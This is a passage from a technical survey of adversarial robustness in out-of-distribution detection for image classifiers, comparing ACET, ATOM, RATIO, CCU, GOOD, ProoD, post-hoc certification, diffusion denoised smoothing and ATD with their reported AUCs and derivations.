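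The change from Tiny Images to OpenImages made near outliers harder to detect even without an attacker. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 96.1% using Tiny Images and 91.1% using OpenImages, compared with 90.0% for plain training. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, the AUC was 83.9% with Tiny Images and 77.4% with OpenImages, compared with 77.7% for plain training. The CIFAR datasets were originally subsets of Tiny Images and have the same image size and similar content. Results from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

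### Why ACET scored 74.5% in 2020 and 4.0% in 2022

Bitterwolf and colleagues had obtained an adversarial AUC of 74.5% with ACET in 2020, also for a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01. On classroom photographs, their network scored 91.2%. The three CIFAR-10 networks trained with ACET compare as follows:

| | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Released with ATOM | Retrained by Meinke and colleagues |
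|---|---|---|---|
| Training outliers | Tiny Images | Tiny Images | OpenImages |
| Architecture | Eight-layer convolutional network | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
| Training code | Their own | ATOM's | ATOM's |
| Training radius | 0.01 | 8/255 | 0.01 |
| Attack | 2020 suite | 2022 suite | 2022 suite |
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| AUC, CIFAR-100 images | 90.7% | 91.2% | 86.0% |
| Adversarial AUC, CIFAR-100 images | 74.5% | 80.5% | 4.0% |

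The newer attack cannot be the whole explanation, because the released network scored 80.5% under it. It might still lower the 2020 score, since nobody has reported running it on the network that got that score. ATOM's code cannot be the whole explanation either, because that network and the retrained one both used it.

The other differences are harder to separate because the retrained network had new outliers, a new architecture and a smaller training radius than the released one. The architecture alone seems an unlikely cause. Augustin and colleagues had trained ACET on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and Tiny Images, and measured an adversarial AUC of 69.9% on CIFAR-100 images. They used an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1, which contains the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01. (The farthest corner of the smaller ball is 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55 from the centre.) But their attack was narrower than the 2022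 suite, so this evidence is not conclusive.

The change of outliers is a plausible cause, because all three networks that held up had trained on Tiny Images. But these outliers were not enough by themselves. The CIFAR-100 network released with ATOM also used ACET and Tiny Images, and its adversarial AUC was 0.2%.

Chance may also have a large effect. Meinke and colleagues observed that training with ACET or ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness, and Augustin and colleagues had several failed runs with ACET. Meinke and colleagues measured the variation over five runs for plain training, Outlier Exposure and their own method, but not for ACET or ATOM. To separate the causes, researchers would need several ACET runs with each set of outliers on one architecture, all under the same attack.

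The two robust networks are 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the retrained one. Perhaps the retrained network kept its accuracy because the outlier term had too little effect on it, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because the three networks differ in so many other ways.

### Larger changes, and attacks on familiar images too

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that earlier tests had used perturbations that were too small or attacks that were too weak. They attacked a range of detectors at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, first perturbing either the in-distribution inputs or the outliers, then both. The table shows AUCs in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over eight sets of outliers. All the detectors except ATOM use confidence.

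| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| Adversarial training with unaltered outliers | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
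| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |

HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy. OSAD adds layers that remove noise and trains the network to reconstruct the original image from its attacked version.

The paper's main finding is that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing. Every earlier method does so when the attacker alters both in-distribution inputs and outliers, even if the detector uses a score other than confidence. When only the outliers are attacked, many CIFAR-10 detectors keep an AUC slightly above 50%, and the best earlier one, HAT with the OpenMax score, reaches 64.8%. On CIFAR-100, ALOE's AUC under the same attack is 31.7%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on only one of the two groups the more reasonable test in practice.

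These results for ALOE are far below the published ones. With both sides attacked at radius 4/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 37.3%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 75.5%. The network in the newer test was already much worse without an attacker, with an AUC of 84.3% compared with 98.3% for ALOE's original default network. The attack is probably not the main reason for the gap, since both groups took ten steps of size 1/255 at that radius. The choice of test outliers also matters. With both sides attacked at 8/255, ALOE scored 51.6% on LSUN and 50.4% on iSUN, two scene collections that Chen and colleagues had also used, but less than 23% on each of the other six sets.

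Some of the new figures may be too high. Most tests used only ten PGD steps and one random start, without the precautions for flat networks. The test of ATOM used 100 steps, and its CIFAR-100 network still had an AUC of 72.8% with the outliers attacked. Meinke and colleagues' suite of attacks had reduced the AUC of ATOM's released CIFAR-100 network to 15.0% or less on each of four outlier sets, using less than a third of the radius. The two tests used mostly different outliers and perhaps different networks, but the gap suggests that ordinary PGD again missed many points where the network was confident.

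Large networks pretrained on many images detect unaltered outliers very well, but they are no safer under attack. Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) showed that small changes to an image can make such detectors mistake outliers for familiar images, or familiar images for outliers. The vision transformer in the table is one such detector. When it used distances between internal features instead of confidence, its AUC fell from 99.5% without an attack to 49.5% when the outliers were attacked, and to 0.0% when the familiar images were attacked as well.

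### No new attack on RATIO's outliers

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a new attack on outliers against RATIO's networks. Meinke and colleagues did not test RATIO. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that ALOE and RATIO have the same objective apart from the norm, but tested only ALOE. The later results on the RobustBench leaderboard come from attacks on familiar images.

RATIO's adversarial AUCs on outliers therefore still rest on the original evaluation. RATIO-0.25 reached 73.0% on CIFAR-100 images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. If that is its true worst-case AUC, it would score at least as well at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, because the $\ell_2$ ball contains the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Running the 2022 suite on the existing network could test this. The argument does not apply at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, because the corners of that ball are at an $\ell_2$ distance of about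 1.7 from the centre, outside the $\ell_2$ ball.

Some indirect evidence suggests that RATIO would hold up better under attack than the retrained ACET did. Meinke and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained to be robust on familiar images, with a radius of 8/255. Under attack at a radius of 0.01, its AUC fell only from 82.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100 images and from 90.0% to 84.0% on house numbers. RATIO, unlike ACET, includes this kind of training. But ALOE includes it too, and its AUC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 78.8% to 47.6% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the outliers at 8/255.

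## 2019 to 2023: proved limits on confidence (CCU, GOOD and ProoD)

ATOM's networks withstood their developers' attacks but failed against better ones. The same could happen to any network whose robustness has been tested only with attacks, because a failed attack may have missed the points where the network is confident. A certificate is a mathematical proof that confidence never exceeds some ceiling within the perturbation ball, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

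A proven upper limit on a classifier's confidence is useful only if it is below 100%, since 100% is a correct limit for every network. It is hard to build a classifier that has a low provable limit on outliers and still has high confidence on familiar images. Three methods from the group behind ACET and RATIO attempt this: CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) and ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector).

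### CCU: adding density models to the classifier

The best prediction under an outlier penalty is a weighted average of an ordinary prediction and the uniform distribution. In CCU, Meinke and Hein made this average the classifier itself:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,\text{in})\, p(x|\text{in}) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, p(x|\text{out})}{p(x|\text{in}) + \lambda\, p(x|\text{out})}.$$

An ordinary network supplies $p(y|x,\text{in})$. The densities of familiar images and outliers are Gaussian mixtures, each a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps:

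$$p(x|\text{in}) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-d(x,\mu_k)^2 / 2\sigma_k^2}, \qquad p(x|\text{out}) = \sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2 / 2\theta_l^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, and $\mu_k$ and $\nu_l$ are the centres of the bumps. Gaussian mixtures are crude models of images, but their behaviour far from the data is easy to control. During training, Meinke and Hein kept every outlier bump at least twice as wide as the widest familiar bump. The familiar density therefore falls towards zero much faster than the outlier density far from the data.

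Let $r(x) = p(x|\text{in}) / (\lambda\, p(x|\text{out}))$. Since $p(y|x,\text{in})$ cannot exceed 1,

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x) \le \frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K r(x)}{1 + r(x)}.$$

Suppose a one-dimensional example has ten classes, $\lambda = 1$, one familiar bump of width 1 and one outlier bump of width 2, both centred at zero. Then $r = 2e^{-3d^2/8}$ at distance $d$ from the centre, and the confidence is at most 70% at the centre, 15.8% at distance 3 and 10.4% at distance 4. The ordinary network may still approach 100% confidence far away, as the theorem on ReLU networks predicts, but its output has almost no weight there.

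The same idea yields a ceiling for a whole ball of radius $R$ around a point $x_0$. By the triangle inequality, no point in the ball is more than $R$ closer to a familiar centre than $x_0$ is, or more than $R$ farther from an outlier centre. So $r$ is nowhere larger than

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \exp\!\big(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k) - R,\, 0\}^2 / 2\sigma_k^2\big)}{\sum_l \beta_l \exp\!\big(-(d(x_0,\nu_l) + R)^2 / 2\theta_l^2\big)}.$$

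For a ball of radius 1 around the point at distance 4, this gives an upper bound of 40%. The true maximum is at most 15.8%, because every point in the ball is at least 3 from the centre. The bound is loose because it allows a point to move toward the familiar bump and away from the outlier bump at once, which is impossible when the bumps share a centre.

Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each one in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum possible confidence (11% for ten classes). The attacks on noise that always succeeded against Outlier Exposure searched within these balls. Even if every attacked image reached the proved limit, CCU's AUC would be 99.92% for house numbers, 94.71% for CIFAR-10 and 98.70% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower because CCU's confidence is below 11% on 5.29% of the CIFAR-10 test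 images.

CCU had little effect on ordinary performance. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, against 5.6% for plain training, though on CIFAR-100 the error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%. The CIFAR-10 classifier distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 94.2%, close to Outlier Exposure's 95.3%.

### Why CCU's ceilings are empty near the data

Noise is an easy case for the certificate. A mixture of a hundred Gaussians cannot distinguish a photograph of a chimpanzee from one of a dog, so the ratio $r$ is not small near familiar images, and the ceiling on confidence is useless there. The certificate also fails for $\ell_\infty$ balls, even around noise.

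CCU's bound holds on Mahalanobis balls, which are ellipsoids in pixel space. Certifying an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a cube, requires an ellipsoid that contains it. The cube's corners are $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as far from its centre as its faces. The ellipsoid is also extremely flat, because a step in the direction in which the training images vary least can contribute up to 1,000 times as much to the Mahalanobis distance as an equally long step in the direction in which they vary most. An ellipsoid that contains the cube is therefore enormous, and the bound on confidence within it is close to 100%.

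Bitterwolf and colleagues carried out this conversion. Even for uniform noise, the ceilings were higher than the confidence on any familiar test image, so the guaranteed AUC was 0. CCU also failed under an actual attack on natural images, which used a radius of 0.01 and cut a CIFAR-10 network's AUC on CIFAR-100 images from 93.0% to 23.3%.

### Interval bound propagation

GOOD drops the density models and bounds the network's output with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each pixel value with an interval and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output.

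Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The network has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2).$$

The largest value of $h_1$ combines the largest $x_1$ with the smallest $x_2$, which gives 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The smallest is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the same way, $h_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. In general, the upper and lower ends of the intervals after a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are

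$$\overline{z} = \max\!\big(0,\; W^+ \overline{z}_{\text{prev}} + W^- \underline{z}_{\text{prev}} + b\big), \qquad \underline{z} = \max\!\big(0,\; W^+ \underline{z}_{\text{prev}} + W^- \overline{z}_{\text{prev}} + b\big),$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. Computing both ends takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, far less than a PGD search.

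The intervals are exact after one layer but can become too wide after that. If the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, IBP gives an upper limit of 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. But both neurons are active throughout the ball, so $h_1 - h_2$ equals $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the true maximum is 0.1. IBP's limit is too high because it combines the highest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$, with the lowest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer, and unless the network was trained with the bounds in mind, the upper limit on its confidence is usually 100%. GOOD therefore trains the network to make the bounds small.

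### From intervals to a ceiling on confidence

Softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits, so Bitterwolf and colleagues bound those differences directly. Let $w_k$ be the weights of logit $k$ and $b_k$ its offset, and let $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ be the interval ends after the last hidden layer. Then no point in the ball has a difference $f_k - f_l$ above

$$D_{kl} = (w_k - w_l)^+ \cdot \overline{z} + (w_k - w_l)^- \cdot \underline{z} + b_k - b_l.$$

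Subtracting the weights first removes some of the slack. Suppose the two logits in the example are $f_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $f_2 = h_2$. Bounding the logits separately limits their difference to 2.3 − 0.8 = 1.5. Subtracting first cancels $h_2$ and lowers the limit to 1.1.

Putting these limits into the softmax gives the certificate:

$$\max_{u \in B_\infty(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{Conf}(u) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-D_{kl}}}.$$

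In the example, $D_{12} = 1.1$ and $D_{21} = -0.5$, so the confidence is at most $1/(1 + e^{-1.1})$, or 75.0%. This bound happens to equal the true maximum. With separate intervals, the bound would have been 81.8%.

### GOOD's training loss

Minimising this ceiling directly caused numerical problems, because the $D_{kl}$ are huge at the start of training. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced every term in the sum by the smallest one, which gives a simpler, weaker ceiling of $e^M / K$, where $M$ is the largest of all the $D_{kl}$. For ten classes, $M = 1$ corresponds to a ceiling of 27%. The loss on an outlier $z$ is

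$$L_{\text{CUB}}(z; \epsilon) = \log\!\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} M^2\Big).$$

This loss term reaches zero only when the network provably gives a uniform prediction everywhere in the ball. The logarithm keeps large bounds from overwhelming the loss on familiar images, since a bound of 1,000 adds only about 13 to the loss. When $M$ is small, the term is close to $M^2/2$, so training still pushes the bound toward zero.

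Training was still delicate, because applying the full outlier loss from the start made the network collapse to a uniform prediction on every input and never recover. For house numbers and CIFAR-10, training therefore started from a network trained with CEDA and took 900 epochs. The radius increased over about the first 200 epochs, and the weight of the outlier loss increased over about the first 300.

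The training outliers were 50 million Tiny Images, some of which show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes even after filtering. On such an image, the network's confidence can be provably low only if its confidence on in-distribution images drops too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore introduced a quantile version, which ranks the outliers in each batch by their loss and applies the bound only to those with the lowest loss. For the others it sets $\epsilon = 0$, so the loss covers only the unaltered image. GOOD-80 applies the bound to 80% of the outliers (102 of the 128 in each batch), and GOOD-100 applies it to all of them.

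### What GOOD guarantees

The results on house numbers were the strongest. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.03, GOOD-100 had a guaranteed AUC of 97.3% on CIFAR-100 images, 98.1% on CIFAR-10 images and 98.9% on classroom photographs. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for plain training. The guaranteed AUC was lower on blurred noise, at 73.5%, perhaps because house numbers are similarly smooth.

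For CIFAR-10 the radius was only 0.01, and there was a clear conflict between proved and ordinary detection. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC, CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, house numbers | Guaranteed AUC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1 | 84.3 | 0.0 | 87.7 | 0.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| GOOD-40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 24.9 |
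| GOOD-80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 94.0 | 38.0 |
| GOOD-90 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 49.6 | 91.4 | 46.9 |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

GOOD-100 has the best guarantees, but on unaltered CIFAR-100 images its AUC is 14.3 percentage points below that of plain training. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered GOOD-80 the best compromise. For the chimpanzee photograph that fooled their Outlier Exposure network, GOOD-80 has a proved confidence ceiling of 22.7%.

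That photograph's ceiling is lower than average. GOOD-80's ceilings average 64.4% over all CIFAR-100 images, while its mean confidence on CIFAR-10 images is 64.1%. The proof therefore often cannot rule out that the network is more confident on an attacked outlier than on a real CIFAR-10 photograph. The low confidence on CIFAR-10 images, which the network classifies with 90.1% accuracy, is a side effect of the training.

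On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, GOOD-100 separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%. Its average confidence on letters was 27.1%, far below ACET's 75.0%. But its guaranteed AUC on letters was only 3.3% and its adversarial AUC was 53.8%, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

The guarantees partly extended beyond the training radius. At a radius of 0.03, three times that used for training on CIFAR-10, GOOD-80 had a guaranteed AUC of 32.6% on CIFAR-100 images. ACET's adversarial AUC in the same test was 34.5%.

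Certifying low confidence on outliers reduces accuracy much less than certifying labels does. On CIFAR-10, an earlier classifier trained with IBP to keep its labels unchanged within a radius of 2/255 had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 90.1% for GOOD-80 at a slightly larger radius. GOOD's training enforces tight bounds only around outliers, so the network's output can still vary around in-distribution images.

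But an accuracy of 90.1% is low for CIFAR-10. IBP's bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, so GOOD needs a shallow network, which has to be wide to compensate. Meinke and colleagues point out that GOOD's network takes more memory than a 50-layer residual network. When they ran GOOD's code on CIFAR-100 with its CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

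ProoD avoids this limit by certifying only a small part of the system. Meinke and colleagues use the same average as CCU, but the weight on the classifier's prediction comes from a second network, the discriminator, with output $g(x)$:

$$p(\text{in}|x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}.$$

The uniform distribution gets the rest of the weight. The classifier $p(y|x,\text{in})$ can be any network. Suppose an attacker makes it completely certain, so that $p(y|u,\text{in}) = 1$ at some point $u$ in the ball. The overall probability of class $y$ is then

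$$p(\text{in}|u) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in}|u)\big) = \frac{K-1}{K}\, p(\text{in}|u) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

No class can have a higher probability than this at $u$. Taking the maximum over the ball gives the certificate:

$$\max_{u \in B_\infty(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{Conf}(u) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{u \in B_\infty(x,\epsilon)} p(\text{in}|u) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

If IBP shows that $g$ is at most −1 throughout the ball, then $p(\text{in}|u)$ is at most 0.269. With ten classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.269 + 0.1 = 34.2%.

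The proof needs one upper bound per outlier, whereas GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of classes. Training is correspondingly simpler. With $\overline{g}(z)$ for IBP's upper bound on $g$ in the ball around an outlier $z$, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-g(x)}\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{out}}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\overline{g}(z)}\big)\Big].$$

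Meinke and colleagues used a five-layer discriminator and a radius of 0.01. They tried ten larger and smaller architectures and found no relation between size and performance. They then froze the discriminator and trained the classifier with the Outlier Exposure objective, applied to the combined prediction.

On its own, the discriminator is a poor detector, with an AUC of 62.9% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data. Combining it with the classifier works because the two networks fail in different situations. The classifier gives low confidence on most unaltered outliers, and when an attack makes it overconfident, the discriminator still limits the combined confidence.

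The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to familiar images and worst-case outliers, which makes $p(\text{in}|x)$ low in general and hurts ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ before training the classifier. This is equivalent to multiplying the assumed ratio of familiar images to outliers by $e^\Delta$. For CIFAR-10 they use $\Delta = 3$, a factor of about 20.

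The shift weakens the certificate. In the example, it raises the limit on $g$ from −1 to 2 and the ceiling on the confidence from 34.2% to 89.3%. A familiar image is then guaranteed to get a higher confidence than the out-of-distribution image only if its own confidence is above 89.3%.

### Low confidence far away from the data

ProoD also prevents overconfidence at large distances, without density models, by keeping all the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative. Each weight is written as $-e^{a_j}$, and training adjusts $a_j$.

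Consider the points $tx$ for growing $t$. As in the proof that ReLU networks become overconfident, the ray eventually stays in a region where the discriminator is affine, so each unit in its last hidden layer has the form $u_j t + c_j$. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so no $u_j$ can be negative. If at least one $u_j$ is positive, then

$$g(tx) = \sum_j w_j (u_j t + c_j) + b \;\to\; -\infty,$$

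because every $w_j$ is negative. It follows that $p(\text{in}|tx)$ goes to 0 and the confidence to $1/K$. The classifier may become as certain as it likes, since its weight in the average vanishes.

The argument fails along a ray where no unit in the last hidden layer grows, because $g$ then stays constant. Meinke and colleagues used gradient methods from 100 starting points to search for such directions, but the discriminator's output eventually fell to zero in every direction they found. The negative weights did not visibly reduce accuracy or detection performance.

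### ProoD's guaranteed results

On CIFAR-10, ProoD has an accuracy of 94.99%, practically the same as Outlier Exposure (94.91%) and well above GOOD-80 retrained on the same outliers (87.39%). The table gives the ordinary and guaranteed AUCs in percent at a radius of 0.01, with OpenImages as the training outliers.

| Test outliers | Outlier Exposure, AUC | GOOD-80, AUC | GOOD-80, guaranteed | ProoD, AUC | ProoD, guaranteed |
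|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| House numbers | 97.3 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| Classroom photographs | 100.0 | 97.4 | 70.6 | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| Blurred noise | 99.9 | 96.2 | 72.9 | 99.9 | 38.2 |

ProoD detects out-of-distribution inputs nearly as well as Outlier Exposure on unaltered images, and it adds a guarantee under attack, whereas Outlier Exposure has almost no robustness. Its guarantees are weaker than GOOD-80's on three of the four sets, though by only one percentage point on CIFAR-100 images.

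The guaranteed AUCs are still modest, and two of ProoD's four are below 50%. Actual attacks brought the AUCs down almost as far, so looseness in the IBP bounds explains little of this. On blurred noise the true worst-case AUC lies between 38.2% and 38.8%, so an attacker can usually make the classifier more confident on the noise than on a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The guarantees are much weaker with 100 classes. ProoD's CIFAR-100 network has guaranteed AUCs between 9.0% and 22.5% on the corresponding test sets. On Restricted ImageNet, the guaranteed AUCs are 57.5% for flowers, 67.4% for aircraft and 65.7% for cars, and the network's accuracy is 97.25%. Meinke and colleagues believe these are the first worst-case guarantees for high-resolution outliers.

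The results are worse at a practical threshold, one that accepts 95% of familiar images. For ProoD's CIFAR-10 network, the guarantee of rejection then covers at most 0.1% of attacked outliers on any of the four test sets. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% of the outliers accepted, so the network does fail under attack. The discriminator alone does slightly better, and provably accepts at most 87.5% of CIFAR-100 images. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, gives useful bounds on the acceptance rate at this threshold.

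The discriminator can also be added to an existing classifier without retraining it. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 images only from 46.1% to 44.7%, but for Restricted ImageNet, the guaranteed AUC on flowers fell by about seven points. The discriminator does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays exactly the same, whether or not familiar images are attacked. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined it with an adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy was 58.5% at a radius of 8/255. Detection improved or stayed within 0.1 percentage points on every test set.

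### Certifying networks after training

GOOD and ProoD obtain useful ceilings on confidence because training makes IBP's intervals tight. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) asked in *Make Sure You're Unsure* how much can be proved about a network that wasn't trained for certification. Their method also handles networks with random components, such as Bayesian networks, which have random weights, and dropout networks, which switch off random units and average the results.

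The method treats finding the maximum confidence in the ball as an optimisation problem in which each layer's output must be consistent with its input. It then replaces this requirement with a penalty for each mismatch, which splits the problem into a smaller one for each layer. Any choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound on the confidence, and the method uses gradient descent to search for the lowest bound. Ordinary Lagrangian duality uses linear penalties, but Berrada and colleagues also allow other functions, which can take account of the whole distribution of a random quantity.

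The table compares the guaranteed AUCs, in percent, from simple bound propagation and from this method. The outliers are letters for the MNIST networks and CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | Radius | Guaranteed, simple bounds | Guaranteed, new method | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
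| Dropout, MNIST | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

The improvement from 0.0% to 29.5% is substantial, but a radius of 0.001 is only a quarter of the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image. GOOD-80 guarantees 42.3% at ten times that radius. The gap between the guaranteed and adversarial AUC is also wide, so these networks may perform much better than has been proved. For the CIFAR-10 network, the calculation took about seven minutes per image.

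The softmax also limits how many classes the method can handle. To maximise the last step exactly, the method tries every combination in which each logit is at its lower bound, at its upper bound or in between. Ten classes give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which a cluster can handle in milliseconds, but 100 classes give about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

Berrada and colleagues also considered random noise instead of a deliberate attack. For an MNIST network, they bounded the average confidence when each pixel receives independent, zero-mean noise of at most 0.04. Bounds that assumed the worst possible noise gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%, while their method gave 23.2%. Meinke and colleagues describe the certified networks as ACET models, but according to Berrada and colleagues' appendix, this network was trained with CEDA, which does not search for attacks.

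### Smoothing with a diffusion model

All the certificates so far depend on the inside of a network. Randomised smoothing needs only its outputs. It averages the predictions over many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise, and such an average cannot change abruptly. If a class has average probability $q$ at $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then within an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ of $x$ its average probability is at most

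$$\Phi\!\Big( \Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{\sigma} \Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $q = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, the ceiling is 37%. In practice one estimates $q$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so diffusion denoised smoothing first cleans up each copy. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the three steps:

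1. Add noise to the image $x$ and rescale it, $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ has variance $\sigma^2 = (1 - \alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. The constant $\alpha_t$ matches the noise to a stage $t$ of a pretrained diffusion model, and $\alpha_t = 0.8$ corresponds to $\sigma = 0.5$.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Classify the cleaned image.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, applied this technique to out-of-distribution inputs. Their certificates cover $\ell_2$ balls and work with any architecture, without additional training of the classifier. The method also certifies robustness on in-distribution images, which GOOD and ProoD are not designed to do. They report average gains over earlier approaches of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 across all their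 detection measures. An $\ell_2$ certificate would need a radius of about 0.55 to cover the $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.01 that GOOD and ProoD certify on CIFAR-10.

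## 2022 to 2026: new outliers, new penalties and smoothing

The proved limits on confidence hold against every attack, but they are too weak to reject most attacked outliers at a practical threshold. The newer methods offer no proofs and are designed to score higher under actual attacks, usually at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, about three times the radius GOOD and ProoD certify on CIFAR-10. Most still train on perturbed outliers, as ACET does, but change where the outliers come from or what the network should output on them. Two methods use no training outliers.

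### ATD and RODEO: generated outliers

After finding that earlier defences failed at 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed their own, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). They argued that real training outliers help only if they resemble those at test time, which they seldom do. ATD therefore adds generated outliers, as Lee, Lee and colleagues had done in 2017, but its generator produces feature vectors instead of images, because feature vectors have far fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate.

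ATD drops the uniform target. A separate network $D$ estimates the probability that an input is familiar. It works on features $f(x)$ from an adversarially trained classifier (HAT) without its last layer. A generator $G$ turns random noise $n$ into fake features, and the two networks train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}}\Big[\min_{u \in B_\infty(x,\epsilon)} \log D(f(u))\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{out}}\Big[\min_{u \in B_\infty(z,\epsilon)} \log\big(1 - D(f(u))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[\log\big(1 - D(G(n))\big)\Big].$$

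With $\alpha = 0.5$, real and generated outliers have equal weight. The real outliers are photographs of food. PGD perturbs the familiar images and the real outliers but not the generated features, because the generator is already trained to produce features that fool $D$. Perturbing the generated features too made the results worse.

The evaluation ran 100 steps of PGD against the output of $D$, so the attack was adapted to the detector. The AUCs below are percentages, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

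| Trained on | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

The best earlier method had reached 64.8% on CIFAR-10 with the outliers attacked. Much of ATD's robustness comes from the features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used features from a classifier trained without adversarial examples, the AUC on attacked outliers fell to 14.7%. With robust features but no adversarial training of $D$, the AUC was still 72.0%.

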